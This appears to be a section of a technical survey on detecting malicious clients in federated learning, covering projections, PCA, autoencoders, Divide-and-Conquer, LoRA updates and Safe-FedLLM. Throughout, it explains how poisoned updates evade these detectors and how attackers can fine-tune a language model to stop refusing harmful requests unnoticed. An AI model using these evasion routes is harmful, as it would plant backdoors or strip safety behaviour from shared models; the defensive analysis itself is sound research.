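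This loss matters less if honest updates differ in length. When their lengths have a standard deviation of 1%, PCA misses shifts below about 8,400σ even without projection, unless the server rescales the updates. The loss is also smaller when updates vary in few directions. In the earlier example with noise of σ along 20 directions and σ/1,000 along the rest, projection raises the threshold only from about 5σ to roughly 13σ.

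Projection is more useful for keeping records. At two bytes per number, storing 100 rounds of updates from 50 clients would take 70 TB, whereas short vectors of 4,096 numbers would take 41 MB. If the server uses the same matrix every round, the projection of a sum equals the sum of the projections, so the server can add up any client's short vectors over any range of rounds. This would help it detect repeated small shifts that it can't see in a single round. But the matrix then has to stay secret for all 100 rounds, and the server can't redraw it if an attacker learns something about it.

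### Projecting billions of parameters

A dense matrix with 4,096 rows and 7 billion columns has 2.9 × 10¹³ entries. At two bytes each, they would fill 57 TB, about 80 times the size of the 50 updates to be projected. The server can avoid storing them by keeping only a seed, the starting value of a random number generator. It generates each block of columns when needed, discards it after use, and regenerates the same block for the next client. A dense projection of all 50 updates still takes 1.4 × 10¹⁵ multiplications.

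Hadamard transforms reduce the computation by spreading each update across all coordinates, so the server can estimate its length from a sample of them. The server first flips the sign of each coordinate at random. It then takes sums and differences of pairs of coordinates, repeats this on the results with different pairings, and samples k of the final numbers. With four coordinates and the usual scaling, the vector (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes (2, 2, 2, 2) or (−2, −2, −2, −2). Any two of these numbers, multiplied by √2, form a vector of length 4, the same length as the original.

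The sign flips are needed because the transform can also concentrate a spread-out vector in one coordinate, turning (2, 2, 2, 2) into (4, 0, 0, 0). Over billions of coordinates, random signs make this extremely unlikely. The transform needs a length that is a power of two, so the server would pad 7 billion coordinates to 2³³, or about 8.6 billion. It then takes 33 stages, about as much work per client as the 25 multiplications for exact inner products.

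CountSketch is faster still. It assigns each parameter at random to one of k totals and adds the parameter's value to that total with a random sign, which takes one addition per parameter. However, it needs a longer vector. For a subspace embedding, Woodruff and *Tighter bound of Sketched Generalized Matrix Approximation* (2016) give a length of order n²/γ² for CountSketch, up to logarithmic factors in Woodruff's version, compared with n/γ² for a Gaussian matrix. The server can get both speed and a short vector by using CountSketch to reduce the update to, say, 100,000 numbers, and then a Gaussian matrix to reduce those to 4,096. The second step takes only about 400 million multiplications per client.

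Another approach is to project each layer separately, so that no single step involves the whole update. The server then joins the short vectors from all the layers and runs one check on them, whereas filtering in blocks weakened the guarantee because each block had its own filter. Each layer's relative error contributes to the overall error in proportion to the layer's share of the update's squared length, so the projection can be less accurate for layers with a small share.

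However, each layer's projection still needs enough entries. Shestakov and colleagues tested a rule that chooses each layer's k from a target distortion. For ResNet-18 gradients, a target of 0.3 gave projected vectors with 24% as many entries as the original, and a target of 0.1 gave no reduction.

Most layers are matrices, so a Kronecker projection can multiply a layer by one small random matrix on the left and another on the right instead of unrolling it into a vector. Two matrices of 64 × 4,096 reduce a 4,096 × 4,096 layer from 16.8 million numbers to 64 × 64, or 4,096. Together they have about 524,000 entries, compared with 69 billion in a dense projection to the same size. This saves storage and computation, but the proof requires each side of the result to grow with 1/γ². The total therefore grows with 1/γ⁴, and the method needs a longer vector for the same guaranteed accuracy.

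### Grad-BANT

Clients can do the projection themselves, which also reduces communication. Shestakov and colleagues propose Grad-BANT, in which the server sends a new seed every round. Each client uses the seed to project its gradient and returns only the short vector.

As in FLTrust, the server compares each client's update with a trusted reference gradient computed from the server's own clean data, so it doesn't need a majority of clients to be honest. It multiplies the client's short vector by the transposed matrix to produce a full-length update. The client's score is the inner product of that update with the reference, minus a penalty proportional to the update's squared length. The server excludes clients with negative scores from that round and weights the others based on their current and earlier scores.

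Malicious clients know the seed before they reply, but they can't use it to hide a change in the directions the projection ignores. The server changes the model using only the full-length update it reconstructs, and the score applies to that same update. If PDR's matrix leaks, clients can hide such a change, because PDR scores the short vectors and then averages the original updates.

The reconstruction is correct on average but noisy. With a Gaussian matrix, the squared length of the reconstruction averages (d + k + 1)/k times that of the original. If k is a tenth of d, the reconstructed update is typically 3.3 times as long as the original. With 7 billion parameters and k = 4,096, it would be 1,300 times as long, and almost all of it would be noise. Grad-BANT therefore can't use the very short vectors that are enough for PDR. At a tenth of the full length, each client in the running example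 would still send 1.4 GB per round.

Shestakov and colleagues measured the cost of compressing and reconstructing ResNet-18's parameters, with k equal to half the number of parameters:

| Method | Time on GPU | Time on CPU | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian Kronecker projection, per layer | 6.5 ms | 155 ms | 92.5 MB |
| Hadamard transform, per layer | 55 ms | 718 ms | 181 MB |
| Hadamard transform, whole model | 31 ms | 927 ms | 644 MB |
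| Coordinate sampling | 3.8 ms | 374 ms | 603 MB |

For a dense Gaussian matrix, they list 12 seconds and about 37 TB of memory. Their GPU had 80 GB, so these figures are presumably estimates. They left out CountSketch because PyTorch, the library they used, doesn't readily support it.

The model in the running example has about 600 times as many parameters as ResNet-18, so these measurements don't show that any of the methods is practical for language models. Even for ResNet-18, the Kronecker matrices took up 70 MB, more than the 43 MB gradient they compressed. A server could regenerate them from seeds, but that would add to the times in the table.

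The accuracy tests used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten clients. When 60% of the clients flipped their labels, Grad-BANT reached 83% to 84% accuracy with projections to a tenth of the original length, and 55% with coordinate sampling at the same length. Federated averaging without compression or a defence reached 28%.

Other attacks were harder to defend against. With updates projected to half their original length, Grad-BANT reached 62% accuracy when 40% of clients sent random vectors and 54% when 60% used a version of the Little Is Enough attack. Three versions of an earlier defence that also uses trusted data but sends full gradients reached 86% to 90% in both tests. In the attack with the most malicious clients (70%), Grad-BANT reached 83% accuracy, compared with 70% for the best of these alternatives. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of projection from other differences between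 the methods.

The trusted data must cover the whole task. With 1,500 clean images from all ten classes, Grad-BANT reached 84% accuracy against label flipping. With the same number of images from five classes, accuracy peaked at 83% but ended at 64%, and with only two classes it never exceeded 16%. Training on the 1,500 images alone gave about 61%, so the clients' data still improved accuracy substantially.

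## Experiments with principal components and autoencoders on small models

The first experiments on shortened updates used classifiers thousands of times smaller than the 7-billion-parameter model in the running example. Some researchers kept only the parameters attached to one output class, while others kept a random sample. Both approaches worked well against most of the attacks in the original papers. How far those results extend to larger models depends on which parameters the server reads and how it decides which clients to remove.

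### One output class at a time

Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, studied a narrow form of label flipping. Malicious clients relabel every image of one class (the source class) as another (the target class), such as airplanes as birds, and otherwise train as instructed. Fifty clients held random, equal shares of either CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) or Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing), each with ten classes. The server picked five clients in each of 200 rounds.

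The attack lowers overall accuracy only slightly. When 40% of the clients relabelled dogs as cats, the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 74.4%, but the model no longer recognised any dogs.

Based on the layer sizes in the paper, the CIFAR-10 model has about 551,000 parameters and the Fashion-MNIST model has about 29,000. The last layer of each model has one output node per class, which turns the previous layer's values into a score for that class. Each output node has 129 parameters in the CIFAR-10 model and 1,569 in the Fashion-MNIST model.

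For each update, the server keeps only the parameters of the node for the suspected source class. It collects these short vectors over many rounds, rescales each parameter to mean zero and variance one, and plots the first two principal components. If the attacked class is unknown, the server repeats the analysis for all ten classes.

The airplane node in the last layer is a good place to look because honest and malicious clients change its weights in opposite directions. Let h be the previous layer's output for an airplane image, and let p be the probability the model gives to "airplane". With the usual training loss, an honest client, which labels the image as an airplane, changes the node's weights in proportion to (1 − p)h, while a malicious client, which labels it as a bird, changes them in proportion to −ph. If p is 0.8, these changes are proportional to 0.2h and −0.8h.

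The gap between the two is exactly h, whatever the value of p. The bird node has a gap of the same size in the opposite direction, and the other eight nodes have none, because both clients change them identically. These gaps are exact for one training step from the same starting point, but only approximate over a whole pass through the data, because the models drift apart. All malicious clients therefore share nearly the same shift, the average of h over airplane images, without having to coordinate.

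Earlier layers also change when the labels change, so keeping only one node's parameters discards some of the evidence, but it discards far more noise. Under the spiked covariance model, with noise of standard deviation σ in every parameter and 950 updates, 10% of them malicious, PCA on all 551,000 parameters can detect a shared shift only if its length is at least about 16σ. On the node's 129 parameters, the minimum is about 2σ. Keeping one node therefore helps if it contains more than an eighth of the shift's length.

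Tolpegin and colleagues plotted the updates from rounds 10 to 200 together, with five updates per round, for a total of 950. Pooling the rounds exposes the attacker even when only one client (2%) is malicious. PCA on a single round can't detect a client that resembles no other, but over 190 rounds the server selects the attacker about 19 times, and its updates resemble each other.

Updates also change as training progresses, which could blur the groups, but Tolpegin and colleagues did not see this happen. The reason may be that their algorithm, as written, subtracts the new global model from each client's trained model. Because the new global model is the average of that round's five client models, the subtraction removes whatever they have in common, including most of the normal progress of training.

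In the plots, malicious and honest updates formed separate groups when 2%, 4%, 10% or 20% of clients were malicious, but the paper reports no detection rates and gives no rule for identifying malicious clients from a plot. The evidence that removing attackers would help is indirect. When the attack stopped after round 75, the models recovered to about the same source-class accuracy as unattacked models, although a few CIFAR-10 runs needed another 50 to 100 rounds.

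All of these experiments used clients with similar data and attackers who relabelled every source image. Tolpegin and colleagues left it to later work to test clients with differing data and attackers who relabel only some of their images.

### From a plot to a decision

The simplest way to automate the last step is k-means clustering with two clusters. The algorithm places two centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearer centre, and moves each centre to the average of its points. It repeats the assigning and moving until no point changes cluster. The server then treats the smaller cluster as malicious.

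K-means always returns two clusters, even if every client is honest. It cuts a single round cloud of points roughly in half, so the server would discard nearly half of the honest clients. The server needs a separate test of whether there are two groups, such as comparing the largest eigenvalue with the others.

The smaller cluster is also the wrong one to flag whenever malicious clients outnumber honest ones in a round, which can happen by chance. If each round samples five of 50 clients, and ten of the 50 are malicious, at least three of the five are malicious in 4.8% of rounds, or about nine rounds out of 190. If 20 are malicious, this happens in 31% of rounds. Clustering the pooled updates avoids this problem because the overall majority is still honest, but the server has to wait until it has enough rounds to pool.

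Some variants change the PCA step before clustering. Kernel PCA replaces each inner product in the Gram matrix with a nonlinear function of the two updates, usually one that decreases with the distance between them. This can separate groups that no straight line separates, which is useful for points in a few dimensions. In the running example, kernel PCA would give nearly the same result as ordinary PCA, because the distances between honest updates are all nearly equal and any smooth function is almost linear over such a narrow range.

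Robust PCA splits the table of updates (one row per client) into a part with a few shared patterns and a part with a few large isolated entries. The server then runs PCA and clustering on the shared patterns. If five clients add the same shift across billions of parameters, they create a shared pattern, which stays in the part the server clusters. But if they change a single parameter by an enormous amount, the split puts those five entries in the isolated part. A server that clusters only the shared patterns and then averages the original updates would let this attack through, so it has to check the isolated part as well.

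### Autoencoders

PCA finds the directions in which the current updates vary most, whereas an autoencoder is trained beforehand on normal updates. An autoencoder is a neural network with an encoder that compresses the input to a short list of numbers and a decoder that rebuilds an approximation of the input from that list. After training, it rebuilds normal updates well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the server can use the reconstruction error (the squared distance between the input and the rebuilt version) as a score. An autoencoder with only linear layers learns the same subspace as PCA, and nonlinear layers let it learn curved structure too.

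*Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) tested an autoencoder-based detector on a classifier of handwritten characters. The data came from FEMNIST, in which each client holds the characters written by one person. The server sampled 3,000 of the 9,216 weights in the last convolutional layer as input to the autoencoder. The detector did not use the large dense layer that follows, which contains most of the classifier's parameters.

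The server selected 20 clients per round, 30% of which were malicious. Some flipped the sign of their weights, some added random noise, and others trained to increase the error. When the server removed every client with an above-average score, the model did almost as well as one trained by ordinary federated averaging without attackers. Under sign flipping, it was at least 10% more accurate than with the geometric median.

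The paper also tested a softer rule that keeps every client but reduces the weight of those with high errors. Each client's anomaly score is

A = (1 + its error) / (1 + the smallest error in the round),

and the server divides the client's usual weight by A². A client with an error of 3 in a round where the smallest is 0 has a score of 4, so it keeps a sixteenth of its weight. But the added 1s make the rule depend on the scale of the errors. If honest clients have errors of 0.01 and a malicious client has 0.1, ten times as much, the malicious client's score is only 1.09 and it keeps 84% of its weight. A server using this rule would have to rescale the errors first.

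The autoencoder was trained on client models that the server had collected earlier. If some of those came from attackers, the autoencoder would learn to reconstruct malicious models too.

### Learning what is normal from public data

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) changed the source of the training examples in their next paper, *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*. They assumed that the server has a public dataset for the same task. The server alone trains a model with the shared model's architecture on that dataset and saves the weights after every step. The detector learns from these saved weights, so no client can influence it.

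The detector is a variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a probability distribution from which the compressed numbers are drawn. The encoder and decoder each have two hidden layers of 500 units, and the compressed version has 100 numbers. The input is again a random sample of the update's coordinates, which the paper calls a surrogate vector. Sampling is hard to avoid with this design, because a first layer that took all 7 billion parameters of the model in the running example as input would need 3.5 trillion weights, 500 times as many as the model has.

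Li and colleagues tested three tasks, with 100 clients in each round:

- Digit recognition on MNIST, with a logistic regression model of 7,850 parameters. Most clients had images of only two digits.
- Character recognition on FEMNIST, with a convolutional network. Its layers imply about 6.6 million parameters, assuming the usual pooling between them.
- Sentiment analysis of tweets on Sentiment140, with a small recurrent network of 64 hidden units. Each client was one Twitter user.

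In the untargeted attacks, 30 or 50 of the 100 clients flipped the signs of their updates or added Gaussian noise to them. In the backdoor attacks, 20 clients on MNIST and 30 on the other tasks sent updates meant to make the model read 7 as 5 in the image tasks and classify any text containing "I ate a sandwich" as positive in the tweet task.

The paper reports detection as an F1 score, which combines the share of removed clients that were malicious with the share of malicious clients that the server removed. A score of 1 means the server removed every malicious client and no others.

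| Attack | MNIST | FEMNIST | Sentiment140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sign flipping | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Backdoor | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

The lowest score, 0.87, still allows quite a few mistakes. With 30 attackers, the server could have caught all of them and also removed about nine honest clients, or it could have removed no honest clients and missed about seven attackers.

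In the untargeted tests, the resulting models were more accurate than those trained with Krum or the geometric median, even when half of the clients were malicious. The server compares clients with its own training run, so the method doesn't rely on an honest majority.

That comparison was unusually favourable to the detector. Li and colleagues used the test portion of each of the three datasets as the public data, so the detector learned from examples of the same kind as the clients'. A real server would probably have only data that resemble the clients' less closely, and honest updates would then have higher errors.

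The attacks were also easy to spot. Li and colleagues argue that small changes do little damage and large ones are easy to detect. They support this with a theorem about one training step of a linear model. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who repeats a small shift until the total is large.

### Why the mean is a poor cut-off

The methods in both autoencoder papers remove clients whose error is above the average for the round. Unless all the errors are equal, some client is always above the average, so the server removes honest clients even in rounds without an attack. Li and colleagues present this cut-off as a strength, because the server sets it only after all the updates have arrived and attackers can't know it in advance.

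Suppose 50 clients take part, honest errors vary around 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and every malicious client has an error of 3.0. If the honest errors follow a bell curve, the cut-off has these effects:

| Malicious clients | Cut-off | Honest clients removed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.60 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.20 | about 1 |
| 1 | 1.04 | about 17 |
| 0 | 1.00 | about 25 |

Malicious clients raise the average, and enough of them move the cut-off into the gap between the two groups. The published tests had 20% to 50% malicious clients, the range where the rule works best. Most rounds in a real federation would fall near the bottom of the table.

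Li and colleagues report a negligible loss of accuracy compared with federated averaging when every client was honest. This is plausible even if the server removed dozens of clients per round, because the remaining clients may have had enough data for these simple tasks. However, clients with unusual data tend to have the highest errors, so the server would exclude the same ones round after round.

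An attacker can also exploit the average without knowing its value. If one of five malicious clients sends an update with an error of 1,000, the cut-off rises to about 21. The server removes that client but accepts the other four, whose errors of 3.0 would otherwise have been above the cut-off. The 2019 paper mentions the median as an alternative. One extreme value hardly moves the median, but about half of the clients have errors above it, so the server would remove about half of them in every round.

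A better cut-off would come from errors on clean updates, or from the median plus several times the typical spread. With either rule, a round without attackers could end with no removals.

### Divide-and-Conquer

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr returned to principal components in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021) and tested them against much stronger attacks. Their attackers start from the average of the honest updates and add as large a shift as they can without being rejected. One version, Min-Max, doesn't require knowing the server's rule. It uses the largest shift that keeps the malicious update no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other.

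In the running example, the Min-Max attack allows a shift of about 84,000σ, and five clients sending it move the plain average by 8,400σ. Rules that use only distances have trouble rejecting these updates. But the five updates are identical, so they create a strong leading direction, and 84,000σ is far above the 363σ that PCA needs under ideal conditions.

The defence in the paper, Divide-and-Conquer, works as follows:

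1. The server draws a random sample of coordinates and keeps only those from every update.
2. It subtracts the average and finds the leading direction of the shortened updates.
3. It scores each client by its squared position along that direction.
4. It discards the c·m clients with the highest scores, where m is the assumed number of malicious clients and c is a setting close to 1.
5. It can repeat these steps with new samples, and then averages the full updates of the clients that survived every repetition.

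The server samples coordinates because Shejwalkar and Houmansadr estimate that finding the first principal component of the updates takes on the order of d³ operations, where d is the number of model parameters. With so few clients, the server can avoid that computation by using the Gram matrix of the client updates.

The main tests used 50 clients for CIFAR-10, 80 for Purchase (a dataset of shopping records) and 100 for MNIST. The clients had similar data, and 20% were malicious. The server sampled 10,000 coordinates. For each task, the table gives the accuracy without an attack and the percentage points lost under the most damaging attack. The last column is for whichever earlier rule kept the highest accuracy.

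| Task and model | Accuracy without attack | Loss with Divide-and-Conquer | Loss with best earlier rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 67.6% | 6.1 | 36.8 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 75.5% | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Purchase, two-layer network | 92.0% | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| MNIST, two-layer network | 96.2% | 1.9 | 2.5 |

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed the most damaging attack on Divide-and-Conquer specifically against it. The attacker knows all the honest updates and the algorithm, but not the sampled coordinates. Under the Min-Max attack, the AlexNet model lost 3.5 points with Divide-and-Conquer and 27.8 with the best earlier rule. This difference is what one would expect if identical updates are easy to spot along the leading direction.

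On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, the server filtered out nearly all malicious updates, except in the attack designed against the defence. That attack evaded the filter only by keeping its shift too small to do much harm.

The defence was less reliable when honest clients differed. On FEMNIST, attackers who knew the honest updates cut accuracy by up to 79.3 points, from 86.6% to 7.3%. Attackers without that knowledge cut it by at most 12.7 points.

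Divide-and-Conquer also needs an estimate of m. It removes about m clients in every round, so with 50 clients and m = 5, it would discard about five honest clients in a round with no attack. The mean cut-off discards more honest clients for the same reason.

### The coordinates that the server doesn't sample

The MNIST network has 407,050 parameters, so each sample of 10,000 coordinates covers about 2.5% of them. A server that reads only the sample can't detect changes in the rest.

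Checking only 10,000 coordinates can work partly because the server draws new ones every time. If it always used the same ones and an attacker found out which, the attacker could leave those alone and change the other 97.5% freely. With fresh samples, the attacker can't tell in advance which coordinates will go unchecked. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr rely on this when they assume that even a fully informed attacker can't know the sampled coordinates.

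Fresh sampling works less well against an attacker who changes a single parameter by a large amount. In the MNIST network, the sample includes that parameter about once in 41 rounds, so the server would detect the change about 12 times over the 500 rounds of training. That might be enough if the server expelled the client after the first detection, but Divide-and-Conquer removes the update only for that round and accepts it in the other 40. With 7 billion parameters, the sample would almost never include the changed one.

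Each repetition of the procedure within a round inspects another 10,000 coordinates, but it also removes clients. With 50 clients and m = 5, a repetition that misses the attack keeps 45 clients and discards five roughly at random. If the repetitions are independent, about 17 clients on average survive ten of them, and fewer than one survives 40. The server would need about 485,000 repetitions to have an even chance of sampling one particular parameter out of 7 billion.

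These tests did not measure how well the intersection works in practice, because every reported run used one repetition. A server running many repetitions would have to remove clients only when the leading direction stood out clearly. With a few dozen clients, computing the Gram matrix over all coordinates is simpler, because a shift of a given length then counts the same whether it lies in one parameter or is spread across all of them.

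### Subspaces learned from past rounds

The methods so far analyse each round separately, rely on training data collected beforehand, or pool old and new updates. SpectralKrum, a 2025 method by Tripathi and colleagues, builds its reference from earlier rounds of the same training run. The server keeps the combined updates from those rounds and finds the few directions that account for most of their variation. It splits each new update into a part inside the subspace these directions span and a remainder outside it. It then runs Krum on the inside parts and rejects clients whose remainder is unusually long.

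The two checks differ greatly in sensitivity. If the learned subspace has 20 dimensions, honest noise within it is only about 4.5σ long in the running example. Even a modest shift there would stand out, provided that differences in honest clients' data didn't also spread their updates along those directions. The rest of an honest update's noise, 84,000σ long, lies outside the subspace. A server that accepts remainders up to 1% longer than normal would accept a shift of nearly 12,000σ there, so the second check, like other distance tests, can miss large shifts.

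Tripathi and colleagues report that SpectralKrum was competitive with other defences against attacks that steer the model in a consistent direction, but had little advantage against label flipping and Min-Max. A client that flips labels still trains normally, so its update has an ordinary length. A Min-Max update is an average plus a shift about as long as the noise in an honest client's update, so its remainder also looks normal.

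A learned subspace also depends on the rounds used to learn it. If an attacker has been shifting the combined update in one direction from the start, that direction becomes part of the subspace. The server could reduce this risk by learning the subspace only from rounds in which the Gram matrix showed nothing unusual, though a slow attack might pass that test.

### What carries over to billions of parameters

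How well PCA works depends less on the size of the model than on the ratio of values the server reads from each update to the number of updates it compares. This ratio varied widely in the small-model experiments, but it was never close to the ratio for a full language-model update.

| Setting | Numbers read per update | Updates analysed together | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output class, CIFAR-10 | 129 | about 950 | 0.14 |
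| One output class, Fashion-MNIST | 1,569 | about 950 | 1.7 |
| Divide-and-Conquer, MNIST | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Divide-and-Conquer, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 50 | 200 |
| Full updates, running example | 7 billion | 50 | 140 million |

A server can keep the ratio low for a large model by reading only a small share of the parameters, but it must choose them well. The method of Tolpegin and colleagues has a direct counterpart in language models, whose last layer has one output node for each token (a word or part of a word). Suppose the model has 32,000 tokens and 4,096 weights per node. With 50 clients, five of them malicious, PCA on one node could detect a shared shift as small as about 10σ, while PCA on the whole update could detect only shifts of 363σ or more.

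But the last layer would hold only about 2% of the 7 billion parameters. An attacker who writes their own update can leave that layer untouched and plant a backdoor in the others. Clients that use LoRA often don't train the last layer at all, so the server would have nothing to inspect. When clients do train it, the server would have to test 32,000 nodes instead of ten, and some would look suspicious by chance. The approach made sense for label flipping because a flipped label has to change particular nodes, which an attack on a language model's general behaviour doesn't have to do.

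Random coordinate sampling scales to larger models better for some attacks than for others. If five of 50 clients share a shift spread evenly over the model, the server can detect it from a sample of 10,000 coordinates once the shift reaches about 0.125σ per coordinate, however many coordinates are left out. Five clients at this limit would move the average by only 0.0125σ per coordinate. An untargeted attack needs an effect comparable in size to the true update, which is 0.1σ per coordinate in the running example. If real updates have a similar balance of signal and noise, Divide-and-Conquer's good results against untargeted attacks could therefore hold for much larger models.

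The total length of the shift that escapes detection grows with the model. At 0.125σ per coordinate, it is about 80σ in the MNIST network and 10,500σ in a model with 7 billion parameters. An autoencoder given 3,000 sampled coordinates of the larger model would do worse. If it can't predict the noise in honest updates, its error is roughly the squared length of the sampled noise, and a shift spread across all the coordinates would have to reach a total length of about 23,000σ to raise that error by three standard deviations.

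A backdoor may need only a shift of moderate length along a few directions. If so, a larger model would make the backdoor easier to hide. Divide-and-Conquer doesn't test this, because it covers only untargeted attacks. Li and colleagues did test backdoors, but their largest model was about a thousandth the size of a billion-parameter model, and they didn't vary model size while keeping the attack fixed.

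## Experiments on language-model updates

Organisations that adapt an existing language model often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's own weights and trains a small correction to some of its matrices. Each client then sends only the correction. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this gives the server about a thousandth as many numbers to inspect as a full update would.

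### The size of a LoRA update

LoRA writes the change to a weight matrix as a product BA of two thin matrices, called factors. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. (LoRA also multiplies the product by a fixed constant, which makes no difference to the comparisons here.)

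If LoRA corrects two such matrices in each of 32 layers, a client trains 64 × 131,072 numbers, or about 8.4 million. This is 0.12% of a 7-billion-parameter model. At two bytes per number, an update is 17 MB instead of 14 GB. The covariance matrix would have 7 × 10¹³ entries, so the server still needs the Gram matrix.

With 50 clients and noise of standard deviation σ in every trained parameter, PCA can detect a shift shared by five colluders once it reaches about 68σ for LoRA updates, compared with 363σ for full updates. But the noise vector in an honest LoRA update is also shorter, about 2,900σ instead of 84,000σ, so the smallest detectable shift rises from 0.4% of that length to 2.3%. Whether LoRA helps the server therefore depends on how large a shift the attack needs, which can't be determined from the number of parameters.

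### Different factors, same change

Infinitely many pairs of factors B and A encode each weight change, because (BM)(M⁻¹A) = BA for any invertible 16 × 16 matrix M. For example, if the weight matrix has a single entry and the rank is 1, the factors 2 and 3 change that entry by 6, and so do −2 and −3, even though the two pairs point in opposite directions.

Honest clients start each round from the same factors and usually train for only a few steps, so their factors remain roughly comparable. The comparison becomes less reliable if clients train longer or start from different factors, and a malicious client can choose any pair of factors.

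Comparing the products of the factors avoids the ambiguity only if the server also averages those products. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that scores the products but averages the factors separately, a difference an attacker could exploit.

Suppose five of 50 clients train honestly and then reverse the sign of both LoRA factors. The product of each client's factors doesn't change, so no check on the products can catch them. But each averaged factor shrinks to (45 − 5)/50 = 0.8 of its honest value. The product of the averages shrinks to 0.64, so the whole LoRA correction, including what it learned in earlier rounds, shrinks by 36% in one round.

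Averaging the factors causes errors even without an attacker. If one client has the factors 1 and 1 and another has 3 and 3, their products are 1 and 9, which average 5. The averaged factors are 2 and 2, whose product is 4.

The server can avoid both problems by averaging the products, although the average of 50 rank-16 changes can have a rank of up to 800. Alternatively, it can give all clients the same fixed A and let them train only B. Averaging the B matrices then gives the same result as averaging the products, and a client can't reverse the sign of B without reversing its change to the model. Fixing A also halves the number of trained parameters, but it limits what the correction can learn.

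### Inner products without the full matrices

The server doesn't need to multiply out the factors to compare products. The inner product of two matrices X and Y is the sum of the products of their matching entries, which equals the trace of XᵀY (the sum of its diagonal entries). For two LoRA changes, this gives

⟨B₁A₁, B₂A₂⟩ = tr(A₁ᵀB₁ᵀB₂A₂) = tr((B₁ᵀB₂)(A₂A₁ᵀ)).

The last step moves A₁ᵀ from the front to the back, which leaves the trace unchanged. Both matrices in brackets are only 16 × 16.

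For example, let B₁ be the column (1, 2), A₁ the row (3, 4), B₂ the column (2, 1) and A₂ the row (1, 1). The first client's full change has rows (3, 4) and (6, 8), and the second's has rows (2, 2) and (1, 1). Their inner product is 6 + 8 + 6 + 8 = 28. The factors give the same result, since B₁ᵀB₂ = 4, A₂A₁ᵀ = 7 and 4 × 7 = 28.

For one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and one pair of clients, computing the two small matrices takes about 2.1 million multiplications. The whole Gram matrix for 50 clients and 64 weight matrices takes about 1.7 × 10¹¹ if the server computes each pair only once, about a fiftieth of what full 7-billion-parameter updates would take. The server also saves memory because it doesn't have to store the multiplied-out changes, which would take 2.1 GB per client.

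These products include what the LoRA correction had learned before the round. To isolate each client's new change, the server can add the factors it broadcast as a 51st entry in the table. If g(i, j) is the inner product of entries i and j, and entry 0 is the broadcast factors, the squared length of client i's change is g(i, i) − 2g(i, 0) + g(0, 0). The server can then rescale the changes to equal length and run PCA, Krum or spectral filtering exactly as it would on full updates.

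### Safe-FedLLM

PCA has to find the attacker's direction among noisy updates. If the server's operator already knows the direction of a particular attack, the server can check that direction alone, where noise from honest updates is only σ, and detect shifts far smaller than 68σ.

In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) simulate honest and malicious clients before federated training begins and label the resulting LoRA updates. They then fit a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an update by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the update is malicious.

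The probe uses only the changes in the B matrices of the model's first layer. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, Tao and colleagues report 3.41 million trained numbers at rank 8. That count matches corrections to two attention matrices (query and value) in each of the 32 layers. If those are the matrices corrected, the probe uses about 41,000 numbers. It first rescales them to a total length of 1, so its result depends only on the direction of the change.

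The probe takes the LoRA factors as input rather than their product, so every client has to start from the same factors as the simulated clients. LoRA usually starts with B at zero and A at random values. In the first step, the gradient for B is the full matrix's gradient multiplied by Aᵀ, a random projection. A client with a different A would produce a different projection, and the probe's learned weights would no longer fit. Tao and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation and add that a probe trained for one base model may work poorly on another.

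The paper proposes three ways to turn the probe's output into a weight for each client.

The Step-Level version tests the factors after each of a client's ten local training steps. The client's weight is the share of steps that the probe classified as benign, with older rounds counting for less. In federated averaging, clients normally send only the final result, so the server would need extra snapshots from each client, and the method would depend on those snapshots being genuine.

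The Client-Level version tests only the final update and averages the resulting weight over the rounds in which the client took part. It never excludes a client completely, because the paper's formula gives a client a weight of 0.13 even when the probe is certain it is malicious, compared with 0.99 when the probe is certain it is honest. If three of ten clients are malicious, these weights reduce their share of the average from 30% to about 5.5%.

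In the Shadow-Level version, each client trains a second set of LoRA factors that never enters the shared model, and the server judges the client by this copy. The copy's updates drift less during training, so the probe stays accurate for longer. However, because the client trains both sets, a malicious client could train the copy on harmless data and the factors that enter the shared model on harmful data, and the server would inspect only the harmless update.

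### Results for Safe-FedLLM

The attackers in Tao and colleagues' tests wanted the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Honest clients trained on ordinary chatbot conversations from either LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. Malicious clients trained on harmful material from either BeaverTails or a dataset that the researchers generated automatically. Each of the ten clients had 500 examples, and the server picked three clients in each of 100 rounds.

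The table gives the percentage of responses to harmful requests that an automated judge rated safe, for the combination of BeaverTails and LMSYS-Chat. In every row except the first, three of the ten clients were malicious.

| Method | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 75.8% | 96.2% |
| Plain averaging | 14.8% | 44.2% |
| MultiKrum | 20.6% | 59.0% |
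| Trimmed mean | 11.4% | 43.5% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 16.9% | 67.1% |
| Safe-FedLLM, Step-Level | 76.4% | 58.5% |
| Safe-FedLLM, Client-Level | 66.0% | 56.7% |
| Safe-FedLLM, Shadow-Level | 77.1% | 96.9% |

The attack did not reduce the model's general usefulness. On a standard test of answer quality, Llama scored 2.7 without an attack and 3.2 with one, so monitoring this score alone would not have revealed the attack.

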